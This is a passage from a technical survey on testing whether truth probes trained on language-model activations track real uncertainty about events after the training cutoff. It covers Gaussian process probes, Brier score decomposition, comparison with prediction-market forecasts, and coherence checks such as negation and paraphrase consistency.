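Changing the prompt can help separate support from familiarity. If the prompt first states that Staakess is a city in Marbate, the model has grounds to accept "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", although the names are just as unfamiliar. A "neither" score that measures support should then fall sharply, even compared with a prompt that names Staakess and Marbate in separate sentences. Familiar fictional names offer another control. Dies and colleagues include "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" among their "neither" statements, but a model may treat it as true because it is true in the cartoon.

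### Measuring the probe's own uncertainty

Another approach is to have the probe estimate how much its own training examples reveal about a new case. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who sees an olive in a martini glass and learns that it is a "blicket" might also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but this is because they have seen only one example.

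An ordinary probe is a single classifier. A Gaussian process probe is a probability distribution over many classifiers, which agree near the training examples and may disagree elsewhere. Let g be the probability of a positive label at a given activation. The method calculates three quantities from the distribution of g:

- The judged probability is the average of g, or E[g].
- "Alea" is E[−g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g)], the unpredictability that would remain in the label if g were known. It is highest, at 0.69, when g is certainly 0.5.
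- "Episteme" is the negative entropy of the distribution of g, and is high when the examples have narrowed g down to a small range.

Before seeing any examples, the probe in the main experiments gives g the distribution Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of the probability close to 0 and 1. Each positive example adds 5 to the first parameter at its own activation, and each negative example adds 5 to the second. An example also changes the distribution at other activations, by an amount that depends on the angle between their activation and its own.

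If two examples have nearly the same activation and opposite labels, then, ignoring the method's approximations, g has the distribution Beta(5.1, 5.1) there. The judged probability is 0.5, g almost certainly lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and alea is 0.65. For an activation unlike any of the examples, the distribution is still Beta(0.1, 0.1). The judged probability is again 0.5, but alea is only 0.13, because most of the distribution's weight is split equally between values of g near 0 and near 1, where the label is predictable.

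Wang and colleagues tested the method on image models. They randomly changed positive labels so that the true probability of a positive label was 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The method's judged probabilities were closer to these values than those from an ensemble of 100 ordinary linear probes. When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more examples.

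For a truth probe, low episteme would be a useful warning that a post-cutoff statement is unlike the training facts. High episteme would be weaker evidence that the model knows the outcome, because the method measures resemblance between activations, and a statement with an unknown outcome may resemble a known fact in everything except the answer.

Alea is even harder to interpret. Statements with similar activations rarely have opposite labels when they describe settled facts, but they do when they describe resolved outcomes. This may be because nobody could have predicted the outcomes, or because a better-informed model would have had different activations for the two cases. A Gaussian process probe can show that more examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but it can't show whether a model with more knowledge would.

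### Using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate missing knowledge from chance. For example, a model that is unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because there is essentially one right continuation, "Sweden". "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so any model should be unsure. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

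The true probabilities of the next token are unknown, so the researchers used a larger model's predictions in their place. Both models read the same text, and the researchers selected tokens for which the small model's prediction had an entropy between 2 and 3. They labelled the uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and aleatoric if it was also between 2 and 3. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the small model's activations alone.

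The large model must not have memorised the text, or its confidence would not show what was knowable. For the LLaMA models, Ahdritz and colleagues therefore used 71,586 Wikipedia articles created after the training cutoff. They also balanced the two labels and matched the token just before each prediction. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained on Wikipedia text.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia, small model's entropy | Wikipedia, probe | Computer code, probe | European Parliament, probe | Stack Exchange, probe |
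|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The small model's entropy does badly partly because the tokens were selected to have similar entropy values. Retraining the small model's output layer to imitate the large model raised this baseline to between 0.63 and 0.75, still well below the probe. The task was also easier than a real application because it left out tokens for which the large model's entropy was intermediate. With those included, accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to about 75%.

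Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They gave the small model a prompt followed by one of its own candidate answers, a document separator and the same prompt again. The model should be more likely to copy the supplied answer when it lacks knowledge than when it has recognised that the choice is open. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, this method gave AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy. It failed on the Pythia models, with an AUROC of about 0.54.

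The aleatoric label is, by the paper's own account, a catch-all that includes every fact neither model has learned. This is a serious problem for post-cutoff outcomes, because two models with the same cutoff have no data on later events, and even a widely reported outcome would count as aleatoric. A model with a later cutoff would have learned the outcome, but it would also have learned how a coin landed. Its confidence would make the coin toss look epistemic, although nobody could have predicted it.

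Kamiński and colleagues' later experiments left open whether different kinds of unanswerable question share an internal signal.

### Outcomes already fixed, still open or left to chance

Whether an outcome was knowable depends on the date and on who is asking. For example, a model with a cutoff at the end of 2023 might have training data that support a probability of 0.5 for each of three statements about events.

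The first is that the US unemployment rate for December 2023 was above a certain threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the figure in January 2024 but had collected the survey responses by the end of December. The second is about the winner of a close election in late 2024, and the third is about a coin toss in 2024.

With q = 0.5, each outcome has variance q(1 − q) = 0.25. This variance splits into three parts according to when the uncertainty could have been removed. Someone with access to everything that existed at the cutoff, including unpublished records, could remove the first part. New information that arrives before the event removes the second, and the third remains until the event itself. Suppose that by the eve of the election, forecasts have moved to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The remaining variance is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the new information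 accounts for the other 0.16.

| Outcome | Unpublished at the cutoff | Arrives before the event | Remains until the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Close election | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A perfect truth probe should give all three statements a score of 0.5. Distinguishing them requires a second probe, trained to predict which kind of uncertainty a statement involves. The model could have learned that surveys are carried out before they are published and that coins are unpredictable, so its activations may well contain information about the kind of uncertainty. But a probe trained on these examples could instead learn to recognise the word "coin".

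Testers can avoid that problem by giving the same statement about unemployment figures to models with different cutoffs. The rate for December 2023 was not yet determined for a model whose data ended in October, determined but unpublished for one whose data ended on 31 December, and published for one whose data ran to the end of January 2024.

The coin toss before a cricket match is a similar control for chance, and match reports record who won it. A tester can pair "India won the toss" with "India won the match" for the same match. When India is a strong favourite, the score for the match should rise while the score for the toss stays at 0.5. If both rise, the probe is probably responding to the team's strength or fame.

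The tosses also help check the whole procedure. With 200 true and 200 false statements about separate tosses, a probe without information about the results should have an AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.03. An AUROC of 0.62 would be about four standard errors above 0.5, so the tester should look for leakage or a flaw in how the statements were chosen before interpreting the probe's scores on elections or economic figures.

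## Scoring against outcomes and against human forecasts

Testers can compare a truth probe's scores on post-cutoff statements with the outcomes to see whether the scores contain information about what happened. They can also compare the scores with forecasts that people had made by the training cutoff to help determine where that information came from, since a probe could do well just by following what people expected.

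### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy treats every score above 0.5 as "true" and every score below it as "false". If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election, scores of 0.6 and 0.99 count as equally right when the candidate wins and equally wrong when the candidate loses. Paleka and colleagues point out that accuracy gives a forecaster no incentive to report honest probabilities. The Brier score does give that incentive. In this example, a score of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.39 for a score of 0.99.

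A classifier can also be accurate just by always predicting the more common outcome. In Ye and colleagues' pool of resolved Polymarket questions, 83% ended in No, so always predicting No would be 83% accurate.

The Brier score also has a weakness: it depends heavily on how uncertain the events are. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions have a 50% chance of "yes" and the other half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers with those probabilities gets a Brier score of 0.149. Predicting the 5% questions perfectly lowers the overall score only to 0.125, while a modest improvement on the 50% questions, from a score of 0.25 to 0.15, lowers the overall score to 0.099. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

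### Splitting the Brier score

A low Brier score can come from good calibration, from separating true statements from false ones, or from an easy test set. As *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) recounts, Murphy introduced a formula in 1973 that separates these contributions:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, the tester groups the statements by score. Let N be the number of statements and b the share that are true. Group k has n_k statements with score s_k, and a share f_k of them are true.

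- Reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(s_k − f_k)². This is the penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better.
- Resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − b)². This measures how much the groups differ in their share of true statements, so higher is better.
- Uncertainty = b(1 − b). This depends only on the test set.

Suppose a probe gives 100 statements one of three scores:

| Score | Statements | True | Share true | Reliability | Resolution |
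|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.001 | 0.4 × 0.19² = 0.01444 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.00144 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.008 | 0.2 × 0.26² = 0.01352 |
| All | 100 | 44 | 0.44 | 0.009 | 0.0294 |

The uncertainty is 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464, so the Brier score is 0.009 − 0.0294 + 0.2464 = 0.226. The expected calibration error uses the same gaps as reliability without squaring them, so it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.06.

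*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) explains the formula by comparing the original forecasts with recalibrated and constant ones. Replacing the probe's scores with the observed shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 would lower the Brier score from 0.226 to 0.217. The reliability term is this improvement of 0.009. Giving every statement the base rate of 0.44 would produce a Brier score of 0.2464. The resolution term is the difference of 0.0294 between that and the recalibrated score. Better calibration would help this probe only a little, because most of its error remains when its scores do not separate true statements from false ones well enough.

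A probe that always answered 0.44 would be perfectly calibrated on this test set, but its resolution would be 0. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) shows a similar pattern in forecasts of Italian football results. A forecast based only on how often home teams had won in the past had a calibration error of 0.016 for home wins, compared with 0.029 for the betting market, although the market predicted results far better.

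The less useful of two forecasts can be the better calibrated one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The second has a calibration error of about 0.01 but a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.0085 compared with 0.0099).

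Resolution doesn't measure whether higher scores go with true statements or false ones, so it can hide a serious failure. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a classifier that is certain of the wrong answer every time. Its resolution is the highest possible, while its reliability term is 1. A truth probe can rank statements backwards if the model's stored answer is out of date, so testers should report AUROC alongside the three terms.

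### Stated probabilities as a yardstick

Models' stated probabilities give a rough idea of what score to expect from a probe. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) drew 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 Polymarket markets and asked six models for a probability, giving them only the question. The table shows the results for questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Predicting the base rate for every one of these questions would have scored about 0.216.

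| Model | Listed cutoff | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.183 | 0.173–0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.186 | 0.176–0.196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.189 | 0.178–0.201 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.192 | 0.181–0.203 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.210 | 0.200–0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.234 | 0.222–0.246 |

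The Claude models beat the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033. The larger Qwen model roughly matched it, and the smaller one did worse.

Li and colleagues chose a single boundary, 30 June 2025, so that the later questions would be new to all four Claude models, but three of the models have listed cutoffs after that date. Their counts imply that 488 of the 1,152 later questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved by its listed cutoff, compared with 51 of 1,501 for Opus 4.6. The cutoff dates are also uncertain. The paper says that Sonnet 4.6 came out in December 2025, a month before its listed cutoff, and *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) gives its cutoff as August 2025.

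Leaked outcomes are less likely to have affected the scores of Opus 4.1 and the Qwen models, although the cutoff for Opus 4.1 is an estimate. Opus 4.1 also had the best score, so leaks are unlikely to be the main reason the Claude models beat the base rate.

Li and colleagues also split the Brier score for Claude Opus on the later questions into reliability (0.012), resolution (0.034) and uncertainty (0.215). Perfect recalibration would therefore have improved the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The larger problem was that the model gave similar probabilities to questions with different answers.

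Newer models have not clearly overcome this without retrieval. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 and tested eight models both with and without search tools. Of these, Claude Opus 5.5 did best without search, with a result corresponding to a Brier score of about 0.202, compared with about 0.209 for GPT-6 Astra. With an archive of earlier news and a screened web search, GPT-6 Astra improved to about 0.173.

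In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found worse results on 144 prediction-market questions from September 2026. Without retrieved text, five models scored between 0.258 and 0.300, so none did better than answering 0.5 every time. The questions were harder because Tao and colleagues had excluded markets with prices below 10% or above 90%.

Identical scores on different questions don't necessarily show equal forecasting skill. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) reports a Brier score of 0.186 for its forecasting system, the same as Sonnet 4.5's. But the system used news retrieval and was tested on 72 forecasts it had written itself. A tester should therefore ask the probed model for a probability on each test statement instead of relying on a published score.

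### How many events a test needs

When each group has few statements, a probe can show resolution by chance. If a probe gives random scores and the tester sorts N statements into K groups, the expected resolution is about (K − 1) × b(1 − b)/N. With 100 statements, half of them true, and ten groups, this is 0.0225, not far below the 0.0294 in the worked example. With three groups, it is 0.005. Small tests should therefore use few groups. The tester can also shuffle the outcomes many times to see how much resolution appears by chance.

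In the Polymarket study, which used 1,502 questions, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's Brier score extends 0.01 in each direction. With 150 similar questions, it would extend about 0.03, nearly as much as the model's advantage over the base rate. Douven found that 94 questions postdating every model's cutoff were too few to rank 15 models reliably, and recommends using at least 200 to 300.

Comparing two forecasters question by question is more precise than comparing their average scores separately, because both tend to do badly on the same questions. *ForecastBench* (2024) gives the example of a model that beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. Each model's average score could have a wide margin of error, yet the first model would be clearly better. In Li and colleagues' study, the separate intervals for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 overlap, but Opus 4.1 did significantly better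 on the same questions, by an average of 0.009 with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. A tester should compare the probe with the text-only baseline and the model's stated probability in the same way.

These intervals assume that the outcomes are independent, which *ForecastBench* acknowledges may overstate confidence in its own results. If each event settles m statements, and the results within an event have a correlation of r, then N statements are worth about as much as

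N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For example, 200 statements about 20 events, with ten statements per event and r = 0.5, provide about as much information as 36 independent statements.

A single event can also make an overconfident probe look excellent. Suppose an election with even odds settles 60 test statements. If a probe gives 0.9 to every statement that would be true if one side won and 0.1 to the rest, its Brier score will be 0.01 if that side wins and 0.81 if it loses. A probe that gives every statement 0.5 will score 0.25 either way. The first probe is worse on average but has an even chance of looking almost perfect.

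Testing more models on the same events does little to solve this. On the later Polymarket questions, the average correlation between two Claude models' squared errors was 0.75. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating a test from several starting dates, so that a given election is still undecided on only one of those dates. Doing this with probes requires models with different training cutoffs.

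### Crowd forecasts from the day of the cutoff

To test whether a probe follows expected opinion, the tester needs crowd forecasts from the day of the training cutoff, since later forecasts reflect news that wasn't in the model's training data.

Douven collected such forecasts for 208 questions on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, by taking the price after the last bet before each model's cutoff. At Llama 3.1 8B's cutoff, December 2023, the market's Brier score was 0.232. Its closing prices scored 0.098, so most of its final accuracy came from later information. The model scored 0.394, much worse than even the market's score at the cutoff.

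Two problems in this dataset would also affect a probe test. About 55 of the markets had no bets before the earliest cutoffs, so Douven used their opening prices, which the markets' creators had set, in some cases after the cutoff. For models with recent cutoffs, many questions had resolved before the cutoff, including 155 of the 205 that Claude Opus 4.6 answered, so their prices "at the cutoff" were closing prices. A tester should drop both kinds of question.

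The price should also date from the model's effective cutoff on the topic, if this is earlier than the documented one. Otherwise the crowd has more recent information than the model, and a probe that uses the available evidence well may still seem to add nothing.

### Testing the crowd and the probe together

The tester can then fit a logistic regression that predicts outcomes from the crowd forecast c and the probe's score p:

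log-odds that the statement is true = a + b · L(c) + g · L(p), where L(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

L(x) is the log-odds of x. For a linear probe, L(p) is the weighted sum that the probe passes to the logistic function. The regression estimates the constant a and the weights b and g. If g is positive, then among statements with the same crowd forecast, those with higher probe scores are more likely to be true.

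*Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) explains why log-odds are convenient: independent evidence adds up on this scale. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and the crowd and the probe each reach a probability of 2/3. If they used independent evidence, the combined probability is 0.8, and b and g should both be close to 1. If they both relied on the same poll, the combined probability stays at 2/3, and the two weights should add up to about 1.

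To see how to interpret g, suppose the crowd gave each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happened. The tester divides the events into the 50 with the highest probe scores and the 50 with the lowest.

| True among the 50 highest scores | True among the 50 lowest scores | Weight on the probe (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | Zero |
| 42 | 28 | Positive |
| 28 | 42 | Negative |

If g is zero, the probe adds nothing to the crowd forecast. A probe that followed newspaper columns or polls would get this result if traders had already taken those sources into account.

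If g is positive, the model may have evidence that traders overlooked, such as reports in a language few of them read. The price may also be a poor measure of opinion. If only three people traded, the price might be 0.7 when most people thought the chance was 0.85, and a probe that followed general opinion could then improve on it. Using only heavily traded markets reduces this problem.

A negative g can be a sign that the probe follows opinion. Suppose newspapers are too optimistic about product launches, and traders only partly correct for this. Among launches with the same market price, those with the most enthusiastic coverage will fail more often. A probe that follows the coverage will therefore score the failures higher than the successes.

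Pitcan used a similar method on 19 seasons of Italian football, with forecast weights that added up to 1. When combined with a model based on goals, a model based on shots on target received a weight of 0.35, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. But when combined with the betting market's closing prices, both models received zero weight. A probe could similarly beat a text-only baseline without adding anything to the crowd forecast.

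When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the goals model's weight was −0.225. The market was slightly underconfident, and because the weights had to add up to 1, a negative weight on the model made the market's forecasts more extreme, so Pitcan does not interpret the negative weight as evidence against the model's predictions. Estimating b and g separately avoids this problem.

A forecast can also be less accurate than the crowd and still add information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.126 for an AI system with web search on one set of markets, compared with 0.111 for the market price. A weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.33 on the system (interval 0.12 to 0.47), scored 0.106. Tao and colleagues found no such benefit, since even a combination that gave the market more weight than the models was less accurate than the market alone.

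This regression needs more events than a simple Brier score does, because the crowd and the probe often agree. Suppose their log-odds each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the average variance of the outcomes is 0.2. With 200 independent events, the standard error of g is about 0.26, so a true weight of 0.3 could easily be indistinguishable from zero. With 600 events, the standard error is about 0.15. A statement and its negation still count as one event, so the tester should include only one of them, chosen at random.

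### When the crowd was surprised

Events that surprised the crowd may help show whether a probe tracks evidence instead of opinion, but testing only on those events favours probes that are merely underconfident. Suppose the crowd gave 100 events a 90% chance, 90 of them happened, and a probe gave all 100 a score of 0.7. On the ten that didn't happen, the probe gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.3, compared with the crowd's 0.1.

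*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) measures such differences as the logarithm of the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome minus the logarithm of the market's. By this measure, the probe gains 1.10 on each of the 10 surprises but loses 0.25 on each of the other 90 events, an average loss of 0.12 per event. Many truth probes may give post-cutoff statements scores near 0.5, so this mistake would be easy to make.

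A better test takes all events with about the same crowd forecast and compares the probe scores of those that happened with the scores of those that did not. The table shows how different probes might score 100 events with a crowd forecast of 0.8.

| Probe | Average score, 80 events that happened | Average score, 20 events that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the crowd | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibrated, with more evidence than the crowd | 0.85 | 0.60 |
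| Timid | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Has access to leaked outcomes | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The calibrated probe with more evidence still gives the surprises an average score above 0.5, so if a probe predicts most surprises correctly, the tester should look for leakage.

A probe's failure on a surprising outcome does not show that it follows opinion either. Wang and colleagues describe a film whose opening revenue was lower than all the box-office forecasts. Searching for more information returned only those forecasts, and the models treated the few more cautious views as unlikely extremes. A reader who carefully weighed all the published evidence might have made the same mistake.

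### Why agreement with the crowd proves little

A probe's scores could correlate at 0.8 with crowd forecasts whether the probe tracks the evidence or commentators' opinions, because traders and commentators read the same evidence.

The crowd forecast may also be in the training data. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons since May 2023. A model trained on such pages could reproduce the price without making its own estimate. Comparing models that can see the market price measures how well they copy it. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) notes that these models all move close to the crowd without reliably beating it.

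A tester can use statements about announced deadlines to check whether a probe tracks evidence or opinion. Suppose officials and newspapers expect 200 new railway lines to open on time, but only 35% of similar lines have opened on time in the past. A probe with an average score near 0.35 is probably tracking past results, while one with an average near 0.85 is probably tracking the announcements. The tester can make this comparison before the outcomes are known.

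The crowd forecast may differ from published opinion, because traders may know that railways open late. The tester should therefore measure published opinion separately, for example by counting the articles from before the cutoff in which each line was expected to open on time. A second regression can then predict the probe's log-odds from the crowd forecast and this count. If the count has a large weight and the crowd forecast has almost none, the probe is tracking published opinion.

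Statements that people rarely discuss are also useful, because there are few published expectations for a probe to track. If rainfall in a small town has exceeded 50 mm in 80% of past Junes, a probe that tracks evidence should give a high score to the statement that it exceeded 50 mm the following June. The tester should include other towns where rainfall rarely exceeds 50 mm, so that a general tendency to score such statements high isn't mistaken for success.

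A third option is to use statements that depend on combining published facts. Tao and colleagues describe a question about whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a certain week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. The market probability was 0.06. All four models had the limits in their prompts, but three gave probabilities between 0.43 and 0.60. For a probe test, the facts would need to be in the training data instead of the prompt, without a published forecast that already combined them.

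The tester should choose all these statements before looking at the outcomes. Choosing cases where opinion later proved wrong would bring back the problem of testing only on surprises.

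## Checking whether the score behaves like a degree of belief

A truth probe's scores on post-cutoff statements can be calibrated, and can even improve on the crowd forecast, without reflecting how uncertain the model is. The probe learns to predict labels, and may do so from information the model doesn't use in its own forecasts. Work on the philosophy of belief offers standards for judging whether the scores reflect the model's uncertainty, and testers can check some of these standards before anyone knows the outcomes.

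### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | Requirement | Test on post-cutoff statements |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The values are mostly right on claims the model should know | No direct equivalent |
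| Coherence | The values obey the rules of probability and survive rewording | Compare the scores of logically related statements |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the values works across subjects | Fit the probe on elections and test it on sport or prices |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Change the activations and see whether the forecasts change |

Earlier failures are part of the reason for these standards. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30B. At the model's last layer, the probes classified 83% of simple scientific statements correctly but only 41% of a set of negated ones. When the training data also included the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to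 53%.

Their explanation is that probes learn properties that coincide with truth on settled claims, such as being both true and free of negation. Some of these properties no longer coincide with truth on post-cutoff statements.

They do not remove another objection, which applies even to a probe with accurate probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own view. A probe trained on resolved outcomes can similarly reverse or rescale a signal in the activations. Its scores then show what someone could infer from the model, which may differ from what the model would act on.

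### Accuracy when the model could not have known

Herrmann and Levinstein limit the accuracy test to claims that the model should know and that people can label, which rules out most claims about the future. In a footnote, they suggest adding a calibration requirement for claims that no model could reasonably be sure about, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". Nobody can label that claim, but people can later label a claim about a coin toss after the cutoff, which is just as unpredictable.

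Calibration is useful alongside accuracy but shouldn't replace it, because even a useless probe can be calibrated. A probe still needs to be accurate on settled facts with the same wording, which connects its direction to truth, and its scores need to distinguish statements that later turn out true from those that turn out false.

Herrmann and Levinstein also consider requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They reject this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet. For post-cutoff statements, however, reasonableness is the main issue, and we can check it at least partly against past frequencies and crowd forecasts.

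### Tests that need no outcome

A tester can check coherence as soon as the statements are written. Let s(A) be the probe's score for statement A.

| Test | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "The ceasefire was in force on 30 June 2025" and "The ceasefire was not in force on 30 June 2025" | s(A) + s(not A) = 1 |
| Deadline | "The minister resigned by 31 March 2025" and the same with "30 June" | s(by March) ≤ s(by June) |
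| Conjunction | "Norway won and Denmark lost" | max(s(A) + s(B) − 1, 0) ≤ s(A and B) ≤ the lower of s(A) and s(B) |
| Paraphrase | "Norway beat Sweden" and "Sweden lost to Norway" | The scores are equal |
| Rival outcomes | Three candidates, exactly one of whom won | The three scores add up to 1 |

A linear probe satisfies the negation rule, σ(z) + σ(z′) = 1, only when z′ = −z, where z and z′ are the weighted sums for a statement and its negation. Recalibration can break this symmetry. For example, z = 1 and z′ = −1 give scores of 0.73 and 0.27. Subtracting 0.5 from both sums (b = −0.5) changes the scores to 0.62 and 0.18, which add up to only 0.80. Fitting the recalibration on statements together with their negations avoids the problem, because the best value of b is then 0 whenever the original sums are symmetrical.

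A probe that always returns 0.5 passes the first four tests but fails the last one, because its scores for three rival candidates add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Every test set should therefore include some groups of three or more rival outcomes.

Passing all five would still not show that a probe tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tried Burns and colleagues' method, which trains a probe without labels to give a statement and its negation confident scores that add up to 1. The probes did this but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly. At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true.

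Coherence also cannot show whether a probe tracks truth or consensus. If each commentator's expectations are consistent with one another, the share of commentators who expect an outcome obeys all five rules. For example, if two-thirds expect Norway to win and two-thirds expect Denmark to lose, at least one-third must expect both. A probe whose scores matched these shares would therefore be coherent even if the commentators were wrong.

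### Calibrated scores that contradict each other

Calibration guarantees coherence only on average, as Kato (2026) proves in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. The following invented scores for 200 elections illustrate this.

| Elections | Score for "The incumbent won" | Incumbents who won | Score for "The incumbent did not win" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
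| 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The affirmative scores are calibrated in both rows. The negated scores are calibrated too, since they are all 0.4 and 20 + 60 = 80 of the 200 negated statements are true. The average scores, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1, but the two scores for each individual election do not. If the scores were prices for tickets that pay $1 if the statement is true, a trader could sell both tickets in each of the first 100 elections for $1.20 and pay out only $1. In each of the other elections, the trader could buy both for $0.80 and collect $1.

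The obvious repair, averaging each affirmative score with 1 minus the negated score, makes the scores coherent but no longer calibrated. It gives 0.7 in the first row and 0.5 in the second, where the incumbents won 80% and 40% of the time. The Brier score over all 400 statements improves from 0.22 to 0.21, but for the affirmative statements alone it worsens from 0.20 to 0.21. A tester should report coherence and calibration separately, and repeat both checks after any repair.

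### How coherent forecasts and probe scores are

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how often language-model forecasters produce such contradictions. They counted a violation when the contradiction was at least as serious as giving a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The table shows the violation rates of OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, on four of their ten consistency rules.

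| Rule | Prediction-platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| One event implies another | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% |

The last two rules only set limits, so they are easier to satisfy than rules that require an exact value. Consistency also did not always go with accuracy. Across the forecasters tested, more serious negation violations correlated with worse Brier scores on the platform questions (0.60) but with better ones on the news questions (−0.36).

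Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and the event's negation should add up to 1, but their sum had a root-mean-square error of about 0.22.

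Yuan and colleagues found that replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Platt scaling, which recalibrates forecasts using two fitted numbers, increased violations of the negation and rival-outcome rules by 28%. A model trained to reconcile the forecasts improved the Brier score by 9.3% with GPT-5.1's written reasoning, but by only 2.7% without it. Making forecasts coherent therefore does little to improve their accuracy without information about which one to trust.

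Other studies find more consistency. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency between the possible outcomes of a single event for most models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that contradictions between different ways of asking are much rarer in the most capable models. Measured coherence also depends on how the probability is read. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the negation error for Qwen3.8-27B was 0.293 when measured from the probabilities of the first answer token, but 0.122 when the model wrote its probability out. Incoherence in one kind of reading may therefore be weak evidence of incoherence in another.

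*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) directly tested the coherence of probe scores in 12 models by applying the three-way probe to single statements and to conditional ones of the form "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of pairs obeyed all the coherence rules exactly, but the violations were usually small. The median adjustment needed to make the scores coherent was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word definitions.

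None of these statements concerned events after the training cutoff. On settled facts, a probe that gives a true statement 0.99 and its negation 0.01 is coherent simply because it is accurate. Post-cutoff statements are a harder test because the scores must be coherent without a known answer. A probe has one advantage over a forecaster that searches and reasons afresh each time, because the same model and prompt produce essentially the same activations. Contradictory scores therefore reflect differences in wording rather than random variation between runs.

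### Treating invented statements as true

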